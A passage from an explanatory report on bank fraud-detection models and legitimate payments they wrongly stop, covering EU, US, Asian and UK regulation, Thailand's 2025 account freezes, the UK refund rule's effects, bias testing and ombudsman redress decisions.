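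The exception changes little for an ordinary payment model. A system that scores the Lisbon homeowner's €4,000 transfer does not assess whether she could repay a loan, so point 5(b) would not cover it anyway. The exception matters more for a lender's system that checks loan applications for forged payslips.

Recital 58 treats credit scoring as high-risk because a poor score can cut someone off from money, housing or electricity, and because scoring can repeat old patterns of discrimination. It says that systems "provided for by Union law" to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk, but gives no separate reason. In response to a Commission consultation, the Electronic Money Association argued that such systems serve a legitimate purpose in preventing risk, and wanted the exception to cover money-laundering checks too (EMA, 2025). Preventing risk is a fair reason to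 treat these systems differently, but a frozen account can also leave someone unable to pay for housing or electricity.

The exception depends on what the system is for. The law firm William Fry notes that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems focus on intended purpose. If the homeowner's bank also built its fraud score to help decide on her overdraft, it could hardly rely on the exception for that second use. It would have some time to comply, though, because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed many high-risk duties. National Law Review reports that the compliance date for credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

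Some of the AI Act's prohibitions can still affect a fraud model. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Recital 42 distinguishes this from using suspicious transactions to assess the likelihood of fraud by businesses. A model that flags the roofer because several victims paid his account therefore falls outside the ban, but one that flagged him only for his age, nationality and address would be much harder to defend. Data-protection and payment law also apply in full, whatever the model's risk category under the Act.

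### What payment law already requires

The technical standards under PSD2, which the Commission adopted in November 2017, are binding. Article 2 requires banks to monitor payments for fraud and to consider at least five things:

- lists of stolen or compromised login details
- the amount of the payment
- known fraud scenarios
- signs of malicious software during the login
- unusual use of a device or app that the bank supplied

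Most items on the list help detect thieves who get into someone else's account. Only the amount and the known fraud scenarios help much when a criminal has tricked the customer into paying.

Banks must also document, test and audit their security measures. If a bank uses its risk analysis to skip strong customer authentication for low-risk payments, auditors must examine its method, model and reported fraud rates every year. An outside auditor must do this in the first year and at least every three years after that.

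To skip authentication for transfers of up to €500, the bank must keep fraud at or below 0.005% of the value of its remote transfers. For transfers of up to €100, the limit is 0.015%. A bank that exceeds the limit for two quarters in a row loses the exemption. The standards set no limit on how many legitimate payments a bank can stop, so a bank that is close to losing the exemption can protect it by refusing more legitimate payments.

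The Payment Services Regulation should lead to new standards. Article 89 of the Commission's 2023 proposal tasked the EBA with drafting technical requirements for transaction monitoring, along with new standards on authentication. The EBA could use these to specify how banks should test for false positives, which the current standards do not specify.

### Guidance in four countries

| Document | Does it bind? | Does it cover a fraud model? |
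|---|---|---|
| US: interagency guidance on model risk, April 2026 | No | Statistical models, yes; fixed rules, generative AI and AI agents, no |
| Singapore: guidelines on AI risk, October 2026 | Not as law; they take effect in stages from October 2027 | Yes, if it uses any form of AI |
| India: report of the Reserve Bank's committee on AI, August 2025 | No; recommendations only | Yes, if it uses AI |
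| UK: Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, in effect since May 2024 | Not as rules, but supervisors expect compliance | Yes, at banks with approval to use their own models for capital requirements |

The American guidance is the mildest. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal bank regulators, states that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to legal violations or unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that it replaced a 2011 framework and a 2021 statement on models for money-laundering checks. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the agencies plan to ask for public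 comment on AI models, including the generative and agentic kinds that the guidance leaves out.

The Federal Reserve's guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and most of its examples are problems for the bank itself, such as financial losses and errors in its accounts. The wrongly declined rent payment cost the Columbus tenant $115 and her bank almost nothing, so a bank could follow this guidance carefully and still treat her loss as trivial. But the guidance generally treats models that help meet regulatory requirements as riskier, which could bring a fraud model closer scrutiny.

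The Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines on AI risk management apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks with clear accountability, and that the authority will consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents. The expectations on oversight and risk management start in October 2027. The expectations on life-cycle controls, skills and resources follow a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The controls most likely to catch a badly performing model therefore take effect last. Ignoring the guidelines is not an offence, but the authority can consider it when assessing a bank's risk.

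India's committee recommended that boards approve an AI policy and that banks keep an inventory of their AI systems, audit them and report incidents. The Reserve Bank's separate directions on digital payment security, first issued in 2021, do bind banks and require them to document how their systems identify suspicious behaviour and to review the alerts periodically.

Under the British principles, the board is responsible for the framework and a named senior manager should be accountable for it. Unlike the US guidance, the principles also state that banks should consider similar controls for complex rule-based systems that affect important decisions. This matters because many fraud systems combine a statistical score with fixed rules, and a customer cannot tell which one stopped her payment. The FCA said in September 2025 that it did not plan new rules for AI and would rely on existing ones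 such as the Consumer Duty.

### What a supervisor could ask to see

None of these documents contains a checklist for fraud models, but a supervisor could reasonably draw the following requests from them.

| Subject | What the bank could show | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Tests on payments made after those the model learned from, checked by people who did not build it | The only accuracy figures come from the supplier |
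| Threshold | A dated decision that estimates frauds caught, honest payments stopped and the cost of each | A default setting that nobody can explain |
| Drift, meaning a decline in performance as behaviour changes | Monthly alert rates and outcomes, by type of payment and customer | Alerts double and nobody investigates |
| Outside vendor | The bank's own tests on its own customers, and notice of each new version | The bank learns of an update from complaints |
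| Human override | How often analysts reverse the model, and how long they take | Analysts uphold nearly every alert |
| Records | The score, main signals, model version and threshold for each stopped payment | The bank cannot reconstruct last month's refusals |
| Board | Reports that put wrongly stopped payments beside fraud losses | Reports that cover only fraud losses |

Validation is difficult because the Federal Reserve's guidance recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, and a refused payment has none. The bank could release a random sample of flagged payments to see which were fraudulent. At the middle threshold in the earlier invented example, about 13 of every 200 released payments would be frauds, costing €52,000 at €4,000 each, and the bank might have been able to protect some of the victims. It would be kinder to investigate a random sample of refusals thoroughly,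 by phoning the payers, asking for invoices and checking months later whether anyone had reported the recipient.

A bank needs to justify its threshold separately from the model, because lowering the threshold alone can stop many more honest payments. A bank might lower it for good reason during a wave of fraud and then forget to raise it again. The supervisor should also ask whether the bank counted its customers' costs, such as late fees and lost deposits.

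How often analysts overrule the fraud model can show whether they are using their own judgment. If about 93% of alerts are false but analysts release only 5% of the payments they review, either they see a very unusual selection of alerts or they are approving the software's decisions. Nobody can intervene within the ten seconds allowed for an instant payment in the EU, so the useful figure there is how often the bank reverses its decision after a customer complains.

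A bank remains responsible for a model it buys. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the Singaporean guidelines hold financial institutions accountable for AI that other companies develop or operate for them. The US guidance recommends that a bank validate a vendor's product and monitor its results, even if the vendor withholds its code and data. EU banks face a stricter rule under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Their contracts for technology that supports critical functions must give the bank and its supervisor rights of access and audit.

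The vendor may owe little under payment law. The Council of the EU's April text excludes technical services from the definition of payment services. Recital 17 mentions liability, capped at the amount of the payment, for suppliers that fail to support strong customer authentication, but does not mention wrong fraud scores.

### No maximum false-positive rate

The US guidance refers to performance thresholds that the bank itself sets. The EU's technical standards set limits only on fraud. Britain comes closest to requiring figures, because the FCA tells banks to keep records of the payments they hold but has not made them report false positives routinely. Brazil's compulsory fraud records leave out the legitimate payments that banks stop.

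A maximum rate of false alarms would be hard to define. The system in the example wrongly stops only 0.1% of honest payments, yet 93% of its alerts are wrong. A limit on the share of alerts that are wrong would penalise banks whose customers suffer little fraud, because that share rises as fraud becomes rarer. A limit on the share of honest payments stopped would avoid that problem, but it would count a refused €40 dinner payment the same as a refused house deposit. Banks could also meet it by replacing refusals with long holds, unless the limit covered both.

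Compulsory reporting would be easier to justify. Banks could report both percentages, along with the value of the payments and how long customers waited. They would need a common rule for unresolved cases, because a bank that counted every unresolved blocked payment as fraud would make its fraud system look almost perfectly accurate.

### When the errors fall on one group

An overall rate can hide large differences between groups of customers. Suppose the model wrongly stops 800 of 900,000 honest payments from a majority group and 200 of 100,000 from an ethnic minority. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but the minority's rate is 0.2%, more than twice the majority's 0.09%. This can happen even if the model has no data on ethnicity, because neighbourhood, first language and transfers to a particular country can all act as substitutes for it.

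EU law bans discrimination by race, ethnic origin or sex in services offered to the public. The ban includes indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. EU law has no equally general ban on discrimination by religion, disability or age in services, although many member states do. The Payment Accounts Directive also protects consumers' access to an account, including against discrimination by nationality.

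The CJEU's 2015 *CHEZ* ruling shows how this could apply to fraud prevention. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, supposedly to stop tampering, while mounting them at a normal height elsewhere. The Court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but the company had to show that the measure was necessary and did not go too far. The woman who complained was not Roma herself, so by the same reasoning, a bank that treats a whole neighbourhood as suspicious may have to justify this to everyone who lives there.

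In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers more characteristics, including religion and disability, and requires reasonable adjustments for disabled customers. A bank may consider age when assessing risk if it relies on relevant information from a reasonable source. This allows some measures to protect older customers from scams, but the bank may not assume that everyone over 75 is confused.

American customers have less protection against discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to lending, so it generally does not cover a transfer from a customer's own checking account. An 1866 civil-rights law bans racial discrimination in contracts only if it is intentional, and intent is hard to prove when a statistical model is involved. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to treat discrimination in financial services other than lending as an unfair practice, but a federal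 court in Texas blocked the policy in 2023.

### Testing without knowing who belongs to which group

Banks usually know a customer's age and often nationality, but seldom ethnicity or religion. They can still test for unequal errors.

One way to check is to ask customers whether they belong to the minority. Because false positives are rare, a random sample of 10,000 honest payments would include only about ten that the model had stopped. The bank should therefore survey customers whose genuine payments it stopped separately from customers whose payments went through. In the example, the minority makes 10% of honest payments but 20% of the wrongly stopped ones, and a few hundred answers from each group could reveal that gap. The survey should be voluntary, and an outside researcher could hold the answers so that they never reach the fraud team. People who distrust their bank may not reply,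 which could hide the problem.

A bank can also estimate ethnicity from surnames and neighbourhoods, as US regulators have done in lending cases. The estimates are often wrong about individuals but can be useful for comparing groups. They work less well in a country such as France, whose census does not ask about ethnicity. They also raise a legal difficulty in the EU, where data that indirectly reveals ethnicity counts as sensitive. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act widened the legal basis for using certain data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission had proposed extending that basis beyond high-risk systems, which would help banks test fraud models.

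The third method needs no data about real customers' ethnicity. The bank runs invented payments through the model in pairs that differ in only one detail, such as the recipient's name or postcode, and compares the scores. This finds the direct effect of that detail but can miss combinations of signals that identify a group.

Finding a gap does not prove that the model is badly built. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relationship between the error rates in 2017:

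false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If the fraud rate is twice as high for payments from one group, and the model has the same precision and recall for both groups, honest customers in that group will be about twice as likely to have a payment wrongly stopped. The bank cannot equalise precision, recall and the rate of wrongful stops while the fraud rates differ, but it should check that its recorded fraud rates are accurate. If analysts have confirmed alerts about one neighbourhood too readily, the records will exaggerate fraud there, and the next model will learn from them.

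The bank should then retrain the model without the signals that contribute most to the gap. If removing the postcode halves the gap and the model catches 69 frauds instead of 70, the bank will struggle to convince a court that it needed the postcode.

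## How often are legitimate payments stopped, and does making banks pay for fraud increase it?

Reliable figures on how often banks wrongly stop instant payments are hard to find, and the published ones do not all measure the same thing. In theory, a bank that must refund fraud victims will stop more payments, including legitimate ones. British firms say they have stopped more payments since refunds became compulsory in October 2024, but they have not shown how many of those were legitimate.

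### Two meanings of "false-positive rate"

"False-positive rate" can mean either the share of honest payments that a system stops or the share of its alerts that are wrong. In the earlier invented example, the first rate was 0.1% and the second was 93%.

The share of alerts that are wrong doesn't measure a customer's chance of having a payment blocked. If 95% of alerts are wrong at two banks, but one flags one payment in 10,000 and the other flags one in 100, the second bank wrongly flags a hundred times as large a share of its payments.

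*Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, the BIS Innovation Hub's report on Project Hertha, cites reports that at many banks, 95% of alerts are false. Those reports concern monitoring for money laundering, where an alert usually starts an investigation and the payment may go ahead anyway, so the figure does not mean that 95% of blocked payments are genuine.

Hertha's own results are also measured in errors per alert. Its model ranked accounts by risk, and the team could choose how many of the riskiest to flag.

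| Setting | Accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts among them | Share of alerts that were wrong | Share of all legitimate accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | 500 | 25 | 5% | About 0.01% |
| Widest | 10,000 | 7,300 | 73% | About 3% |

The last column is an estimate. It assumes the test included about 250,000 accounts, since 500 accounts were roughly 0.2% of the total. Even at the widest setting, the model missed 49% of the criminal accounts.

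Criminal payments are harder to detect individually than criminal accounts because they are rarer. In Hertha's training data, 1% of accounts were criminal but only 0.04% of transactions were, a 25-fold difference. The 5% error rate at the narrowest setting therefore cannot be applied to payments.

Because the data were simulated, the team also knew which accounts were used for crime. The simulation contained no business accounts, so it doesn't show how the model would treat a roofer who regularly receives large sums from strangers. An earlier BIS Innovation Hub project, Aurora, reduced false positives by up to 80%, but it was also a proof of concept.

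Figures from live systems tend to measure something other than how often legitimate payments are stopped. Brazil's figures on rejected complaints, for example, measure customers' false alarms. Thailand has published figures on frozen accounts, after many of the people affected said they had done nothing wrong.

### Thailand's account freezes

In September 2025, small traders across Thailand could not use the money in their bank accounts. The authorities were tracing the proceeds of online scams under an emergency decree issued that year. A Bank of Thailand official said banks had frozen only accounts that had received money from mule accounts, according to The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025), which carried a Bangkok Post report.

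That rule caught honest sellers because criminals were increasingly using stolen money to buy goods from genuine online shops and reselling them for cash, instead of passing the money from one mule account to the next. The shops had delivered real products to what looked like real customers, but their accounts now held stolen money.

Banks also automatically froze accounts that suddenly received large sums from unusual sources. According to the police, this affected legitimate sellers of electrical appliances, whose ordinary sales can bring in large payments from strangers. In another case, scammers sent 100,000 baht to a child's account, pretended it was a mistake, and persuaded the child to forward the money. The account was then frozen.

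When police ordered a bank to freeze more money than a customer's account held, the banking system displayed the shortfall as a negative balance, which some customers saw. A separate technical fault on 1 September left other accounts showing outdated balances. The banks corrected it the next day, and the central bank told them to compensate the customers affected.

### How many of the frozen accounts were innocent?

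Thai authorities suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September, or about 2,000 a day, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Officials said this was no great increase, and accounts had been frozen at a similar rate for months before the public outcry. Regulation Asia reported nearly 182,000 frozen accounts between 14 April and 20 July, or about 1,860 a day.

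On 14 September officials reviewed just over 100 cases and released 11 accounts. They said more than 1,300 people had asked the government's scam centre to release an account, but only 300 had supplied the necessary information. Officials released the accounts of about 10% of those 300 and said the others showed behaviour consistent with mule accounts.

The reviews don't establish that about 10% of the freezes were wrong. They covered only people who complained, and officials refused many releases because they found a direct link to stolen money, which even a shop that innocently sold a refrigerator to a criminal would have. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact on innocent merchants* (2025) reports that the central bank official also gave a different explanation for the 11 releases, "verification limitations". If that is right, some of the people whose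 accounts stayed frozen were still waiting for someone to check them.

The freezes also changed the behaviour of people whose accounts were not frozen, an effect that a count of false positives would not include. Some sellers stopped accepting transfers. In January 2026 the central bank confirmed that fear of the freezes had caused unusually large cash withdrawals the previous September and led many merchants to take more cash, according to Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026). Payment habits returned to normal by October.

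### What the Thai authorities changed

In mid-September the central bank, the banks' association and the government announced a faster procedure.

| | Before | Announced in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to release a customer found innocent | 3 to 7 days | 4 hours, or one working day at most |
| What the bank blocks | In some cases, apparently the whole account | Only the sum linked to the fraud |
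| Notice to the customer | Little or none, according to many retailers | A text or app message the same night, with instructions |
| Who starts the review | The customer | The customer, until an automatic review is ready |

Thai PBS World's *central bank seeks fix to wrongful freezing of accounts* reported complaints about missing notices and said retailers could not access their money. Pattaya Mail's *Thailand fast-tracks relief for innocent citizens hit by frozen bank accounts* says messages under the new procedure must use the words "temporary transaction suspension" and give the exact amount. Staff check cases in three rounds a day, each lasting no more than two hours. Under the decree, the bank must lift a suspension after seven days unless the police or the anti-money-laundering office has issued a seizure order.

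Officials insisted that the measure had only ever suspended suspect sums and had not frozen accounts. For a trader, the effect can be the same. If a bank suspends 20,000 baht in an account that holds 15,000, the owner has nothing left to spend.

The Bank of Thailand followed up with mandatory guidelines on digital fraud, which took effect on 17 December 2025 and focus on mule accounts, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues Mandatory Guidelines Enhancing Digital Fraud Controls* (2025). Since 12 August 2026 the anti-money-laundering office has been able to refund victims without waiting for a court order, according to Thairath Online's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds* (2026). This helps victims but may give an honest seller less time to prove that the money is hers.

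### What a missed fraud costs the bank

The Thai freezes were meant to recover victims' money from the accounts it had reached. Britain makes banks refund victims whether or not they recover the money, which changes what a bank gains by stopping a payment.

The earlier break-even formula shows how. If p is the probability of fraud, c the bank's own cost of stopping a legitimate payment, and L its own loss from a missed fraud, a bank that considers only its own costs stops the payment when

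p > c / (c + L)

For a payment of £1,000 and a c of £10, the result depends on how much of the loss the bank bears.

| Share of the loss the bank bears | L | The bank stops the payment when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 100%, so never |
| Half | £500 | 2.0% |
| All | £1,000 | 1.0% |

A bank that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to stop even an obvious fraud. It may still do so to protect its customers or reputation. Before refunds became compulsory, some British firms that rarely gave them had fraud rates as low as those of firms that usually did.

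Doubling the bank's share of the loss halves the threshold, but it doesn't necessarily double the number of honest payments stopped. The increase depends on how many payments have a risk between the old threshold and the new one. In the earlier invented table, 3.6% of the extra payments stopped by lowering the threshold from high to middle were frauds, compared with 0.37% of those stopped by lowering it from middle to low. For £1,000 payments, the bank would choose the middle threshold whether it bore half the loss or all of it. For £4,000 payments, bearing all of the loss instead of half would lower its break-even point from 0.5% to 0.25%. Because that is below 0.37%, the bank would choose the low threshold and stop 5,000 honest payments per million instead of 1,000.

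The formula also predicts that banks will be quickest to stop large payments, which matter most to customers. The bank's loss from a missed fraud grows with the payment, while its cost of a wrongful stop, mostly staff time, barely changes. If the bank bears half the loss on an £85,000 house deposit, it saves money by stopping the deposit whenever the chance of fraud is more than about 1 in 4,250, even if a legitimate buyer would lose the house as a result.

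A higher c has the opposite effect. If the bank bore half the loss on the £1,000 payment and each wrongful stop cost it £50 instead of £10, its threshold for stopping the payment would rise from 2.0% to 9.1%.

All this assumes that the bank keeps the same model. A bank facing larger refunds could also buy better data or employ more people to phone customers. Britain has the best-documented case of how banks actually respond.

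### The British refund rule

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most individuals, micro-enterprises and small charities that lose money to APP fraud within the UK. The Payment Systems Regulator introduced the rule for Faster Payments, and the Bank of England did the same for CHAPS, the system for very large transfers.

The sending bank must refund the victim within five business days, though it can pause this countdown to gather information, up to a limit of 35 business days. It may deduct an excess of up to £100. The receiving bank then reimburses the sending bank for half of the refund.

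The maximum refund is £85,000 per claim. In the first year, 108 refundable claims, or 0.07% of the total, exceeded it at the firms Frontier Economics studied. Some banks voluntarily refunded part of the excess.

Several kinds of payment fall outside the rule:

- payments abroad, or through systems other than Faster Payments and CHAPS
- payments to crypto exchanges
- transfers to another account that the customer controls
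- payments for unlawful purposes
- civil disputes, such as an argument over a badly repaired roof

A bank can also reject a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, meaning that she fell far short of the rule's requirements. The rule requires her to heed clear warnings, report the scam promptly and within 13 months of the last payment, answer reasonable questions, and let the bank inform the police. The bank cannot use this exception, or deduct the excess, if a vulnerability materially affected her ability to protect herself.

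The rule did not raise every bank's costs. Most large banks already refunded many victims under a voluntary code from 2019, with the sending bank generally paying the refund and the receiving bank generally paying nothing. In 2023, firms that had signed the code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, while firms outside it, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee, refunded 17%.

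If we treat those percentages as the average share of each loss a bank bore, and assume every victim now qualifies for a full refund, the formula gives these thresholds for a £1,000 payment.

| Bank's position | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|
| Sending bank that had signed the code | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Sending bank that had not | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Receiving bank | No financial reason to act | 2.0% |

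A large bank that had signed the code now has slightly less reason to stop its customers' outgoing payments, because the receiving bank shares the cost of fraud. Firms outside the code have much more reason to stop payments. The change is largest for receiving banks, which can now lose money by crediting a payment, and this affects honest recipients such as the York roofer.

### Did the rule reduce fraud?

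Frontier Economics' evaluation, dated 1 July 2026, covered the refund rule and the Payment Systems Regulator's publication of each large bank's fraud and refund rates. The regulator used its legal powers to obtain monthly data from 23 firms, which handle about 95% of Faster Payments. Frontier Economics also held 25 interviews and received 15 responses to a voluntary survey.

The main comparison is between April to December 2023 and the year from October 2024. It excludes the nine months in between, when firms already knew the final rules and were preparing for them. A regression adjusts for the summer peak in fraud each year. There is no control group, because the rules applied to the whole market at once.

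Losses fell by an estimated £6.1 million a month (21%), or £73 million a year. Under other assumptions about the summer peak and the preparation period, the estimated monthly reduction ranged from £5.5 million to £7.7 million. Losses per £1 million sent also fell, from £181 to £116.

Industry figures appear to contradict this. UK Finance reported that claims for the most comparable kind of fraud rose by 20% in 2025, to £461 million. Most of the difference arises because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counted scams by the date the victim paid. For an investment scam, the bank may close the claim 18 months or more after the payment.

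The dates do not explain everything, though. Even without investment scams, UK Finance's total was 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than two years earlier. The number of scam payments had also risen to 44,600 in June 2025, above its 2023 peak, although the average payment was smaller. Some of the improvement may therefore have been temporary. Frontier Economics' method may also understate scams in the last few months. It included scams that victims reported within six months, but firms supplied the data between December 2025 and February 2026, before six months had passed for the latest scams.

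It is harder to say how much of the fall was due to the refund rule. Incoming fraud rates fell by between 52% and 94% at the five firms where they had been highest, and changed far less at the five where they had been lowest. The new liability could explain this difference, since the firms with the highest rates had the most to lose, but unusually high figures also tend to fall towards the average without any change in policy.

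The law on four-day holds took effect 23 days after the refund rule, and the evaluation did not cover it. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. The longer holds could have contributed to both the fall in fraud and any rise in delayed payments.

Some fraud may also have moved to international payments, which the refund rule does not cover. Annual losses from scams involving these payments were £39 million higher in 2025 than in 2023. Interviewees believed criminals were switching to payments with weaker controls, but Frontier Economics could not attribute the increase to the rule.

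### Did it stop more legitimate payments?

Frontier Economics concluded that fraud controls had caused more delays, questions and other obstacles for some consumers and businesses. The evidence came mainly from interviews and surveys. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Eight said they had introduced holds or pauses for high-risk payments since 2023. This evidence can't be used to work out how many legitimate payments banks stopped, because it doesn't include comparable data on holds or false positives.

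One firm that had not signed the old code increased its weekly fraud alerts by 207% in 2025, and the value of the fraud it prevented rose by 193%. Alerts grew slightly faster than the fraud prevented, so the firm did not clearly become more accurate. We can't say how many honest customers it inconvenienced without knowing how many alerts were wrong.

The most direct evidence of lost payments concerns "pay by bank" purchases. After one bank began asking customers to use a card reader the first time they paid a merchant this way, the share of payments completed fell by around 10 percentage points. Most of the customers who gave up were probably honest, since they were paying merchants. Some may have paid by card instead. The figure came from a company that stands to gain from the growth of such payments. It also complained that customers had to go through between six and 16 screens to pay.

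Firms said they aimed their controls at risky payments, such as crypto purchases and international transfers, and at customers likely to be deceived. One firm said it focused on older customers with large balances and little technical skill. Targeting spares most people, but an 80-year-old making a legitimate payment to a roofer will face more questions than a younger customer would. Delays to business payments were another concern, because they can hold up wages or a property purchase.

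The changes on the receiving side match the formula's predictions. Firms reported freezing suspected mule accounts, closing accounts and turning away more applicants. Some froze a recipient's entire account even when they thought the recipient was an unwitting mule. A consumer organisation described the effect of a freeze on a woman who could hardly leave home and relied on online banking.

Frontier Economics nevertheless judged the risk of people losing access to banking to be limited, partly because several larger firms did not expect their controls to materially affect access. This is weak evidence because the firms were judging their own conduct.

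The evidence against wider harm is also thin. Faster Payments grew by 12% in volume and 8% in value during the rule's first year, so customers did not abandon the system, but banks could still have stopped more legitimate payments than before. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, reported relatively few complaints about delays, though many people whose payment arrives a day late would not make a formal complaint.

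Even a small rise in wrongful stops could cancel out the benefit of lower fraud losses. The evaluation's figures imply about 385 million Faster Payments a month. If the share of honest payments that banks wrongly stop had risen by only 0.1 percentage points, banks would be stopping another 4.6 million a year. If each of those errors cost customers and banks £16 on average, the total would about equal the £73 million reduction in fraud losses. A stop resolved by a short phone call might cost less than £16, but one that made a customer miss a house purchase would cost far more.

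The regulator could have tried to obtain the missing figure. Its compulsory data request covered scam payments, refund claims and the steps firms had taken against fraud. It put its questions about payment friction in the voluntary survey, which drew only 15 responses.

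## What redress can a wrongly blocked customer obtain?

A wrongly blocked customer can usually get the payment released and recover any late-payment charges. Compensation for wider losses, such as a failed house purchase, is much harder to obtain. In its published decisions, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service seldom faults a bank for stopping a payment that later proved legitimate. Complaints succeed more often when the bank then took too long or gave the customer wrong information.

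### Who can order what

| Remedy | Who can order it in Britain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the payment | The ombudsman or a court, but in practice the bank decides | An outside decision usually comes too late |
| Correction of a fraud marking | The ombudsman, a court or the data-protection regulator | The customer may not know that the marking exists |
| Compensation for financial loss | The ombudsman or a court | For anything beyond charges and interest, the customer must normally show that the bank did something wrong |
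| Compensation for distress | The ombudsman, or a court in narrow cases | A justified block does not count as a mistake, however upsetting it was |

A customer who needs the money today has to persuade the bank to release it. She should ask for the fraud team, send the invoice or contract, and state in writing when the payment is due and what a delay will cost. If the bank still delays, that message will be useful evidence later.

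### Why a block can be reasonable when the payment was legitimate

In November 2024 a TSB customer moved just over £6,000 into his TSB account from another bank, intending to send it to his solicitor for a house purchase. TSB's automated system flagged the incoming money, and he could not use it until later the next day. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5491384* accepted that the payment was legitimate and that the block had distressed him, but found it reasonable for TSB to check because the sum was large and he had apparently never transferred money from that account before. TSB had already paid him £75 for poor service, including wrongly telling him to visit a branch. He wanted £600, but the ombudsman thought £75 was enough. He had until January 2026, 14 months after the block, to accept the decision.

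The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, and judges the bank on what it knew at the time. A false positive is therefore not automatically a mistake. Otherwise, a bank 93% of whose alerts were false, as in the earlier invented example, would owe an apology or compensation after almost every alert.

Monzo held a company's £2,900 payment for 40 minutes in November 2025. The director said the delay had made a flight £300 more expensive, but he had no evidence of this and had not told Monzo about the flight at the time. The ombudsman rejected the complaint in *DRN-6029466* and added that Monzo did not have to disclose its risk factors in detail, because fraudsters could use them.

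Warning the bank or scheduling a payment early may not prevent a delay. A Santander customer scheduled a tax payment weeks in advance, but the fraud check began only when the bank processed it, and the money went out a day late. He had no evidence of a fine or other cost, so *DRN-5857448* awarded him nothing. A payment date a few days before the deadline would have protected him better.

In *DRN-6030904*, a Halifax customer had told the bank to expect a large deposit and several large cheques, but it still blocked his card payments and rejected the cheques. The ombudsman found the bank's fraud checks reasonable, but also that Halifax had missed a chance to clear the cheques in advance. The customer and his wife received £500 for poor service, which included a cancelled branch appointment. They received nothing for the more than £1,000 in interest they said they had lost, partly because they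 had always meant to pay most of the money to other people.

New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman took a similar view of a case in which a bank refused to send a customer's $500,000 payment for gold while it checked for a scam. The customer said that exchange-rate movements then made the gold more expensive. According to Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman*, the Ombudsman found that the bank was entitled to refuse the payment during its checks and did not uphold his complaint about the delay.

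These checks mostly lasted a day or less, so the British decisions offer little guidance on the power to hold a payment for four business days. A payment's size and novelty may justify a phone call, but the FCA expects a firmer factual basis for a longer hold.

### When poor handling decides the case

Mrs W, an RBS customer, had paid a US$10,000 deposit on a property abroad and needed to send the balance in May 2022. RBS blocked her account for a review. The seller extended the deadline twice, finally to 10 June, and then sold the property to someone else. RBS unblocked the account on 13 June.

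The ombudsman found in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4919193* that RBS was entitled to review the account. But for at least two weeks, the bank had apparently been waiting for her relationship manager to do something. With a prompt review, she would probably have completed the purchase. RBS had to pay her:

- £8,198.74, the value of her lost deposit
- simple interest on that sum at 8% a year, or about £656 a year
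- £1,000 for distress

She also claimed £30,000 because the property had since risen in value. The ombudsman refused, reasoning that she still had the purchase money and could have bought another property or invested it. She could not recover travel costs she would have had anyway. She also could not recover her daughter's phone bill, because the daughter was not the complainant.

HSBC declined another buyer's transfer of just over £70,000 four days before she was due to complete her purchase of a commercial property. It said she had failed its security questions, but her answers were correct and HSBC's records were wrong. An investigator, who gives the service's first opinion on a complaint, recommended £200. In *DRN-5669140*, the ombudsman raised this to £750 and added £1,070 for wasted costs. She did not get the £25,000 she claimed as her share of the property's increase in value. Her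 business partner had bought the whole property with her agreement, the profit was uncertain, and the ombudsman considered the loss somewhat remote from the bank's mistake.

The ombudsman awards less for a loss that was narrowly avoided than for one that occurred. In March 2025 HSBC stopped a customer's £7,895 payment for a car, but its fraud team left no notes, so another employee assured him that the money was on its way. The dealer let him take the car and, by the customer's account, later set out to recover it. HSBC released the payment the next day and paid him £500. In *DRN-5796304*, the ombudsman found that sufficient because the dealer never took the car back and the service compensates for what happened, "not what might have happened".

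A bank can also become responsible for a delay caused by another bank's checks if it promises the customer when the payment will arrive. Weeks before buying a house, a Barclays customer asked at his branch how to send the money. Staff told him a CHAPS payment would definitely arrive the same day. He paid on 28 March 2025, but the solicitor's bank held the money for compliance checks until 1 April, and the seller charged him £5,481.95. Each bank told him to take up the delay with the other.

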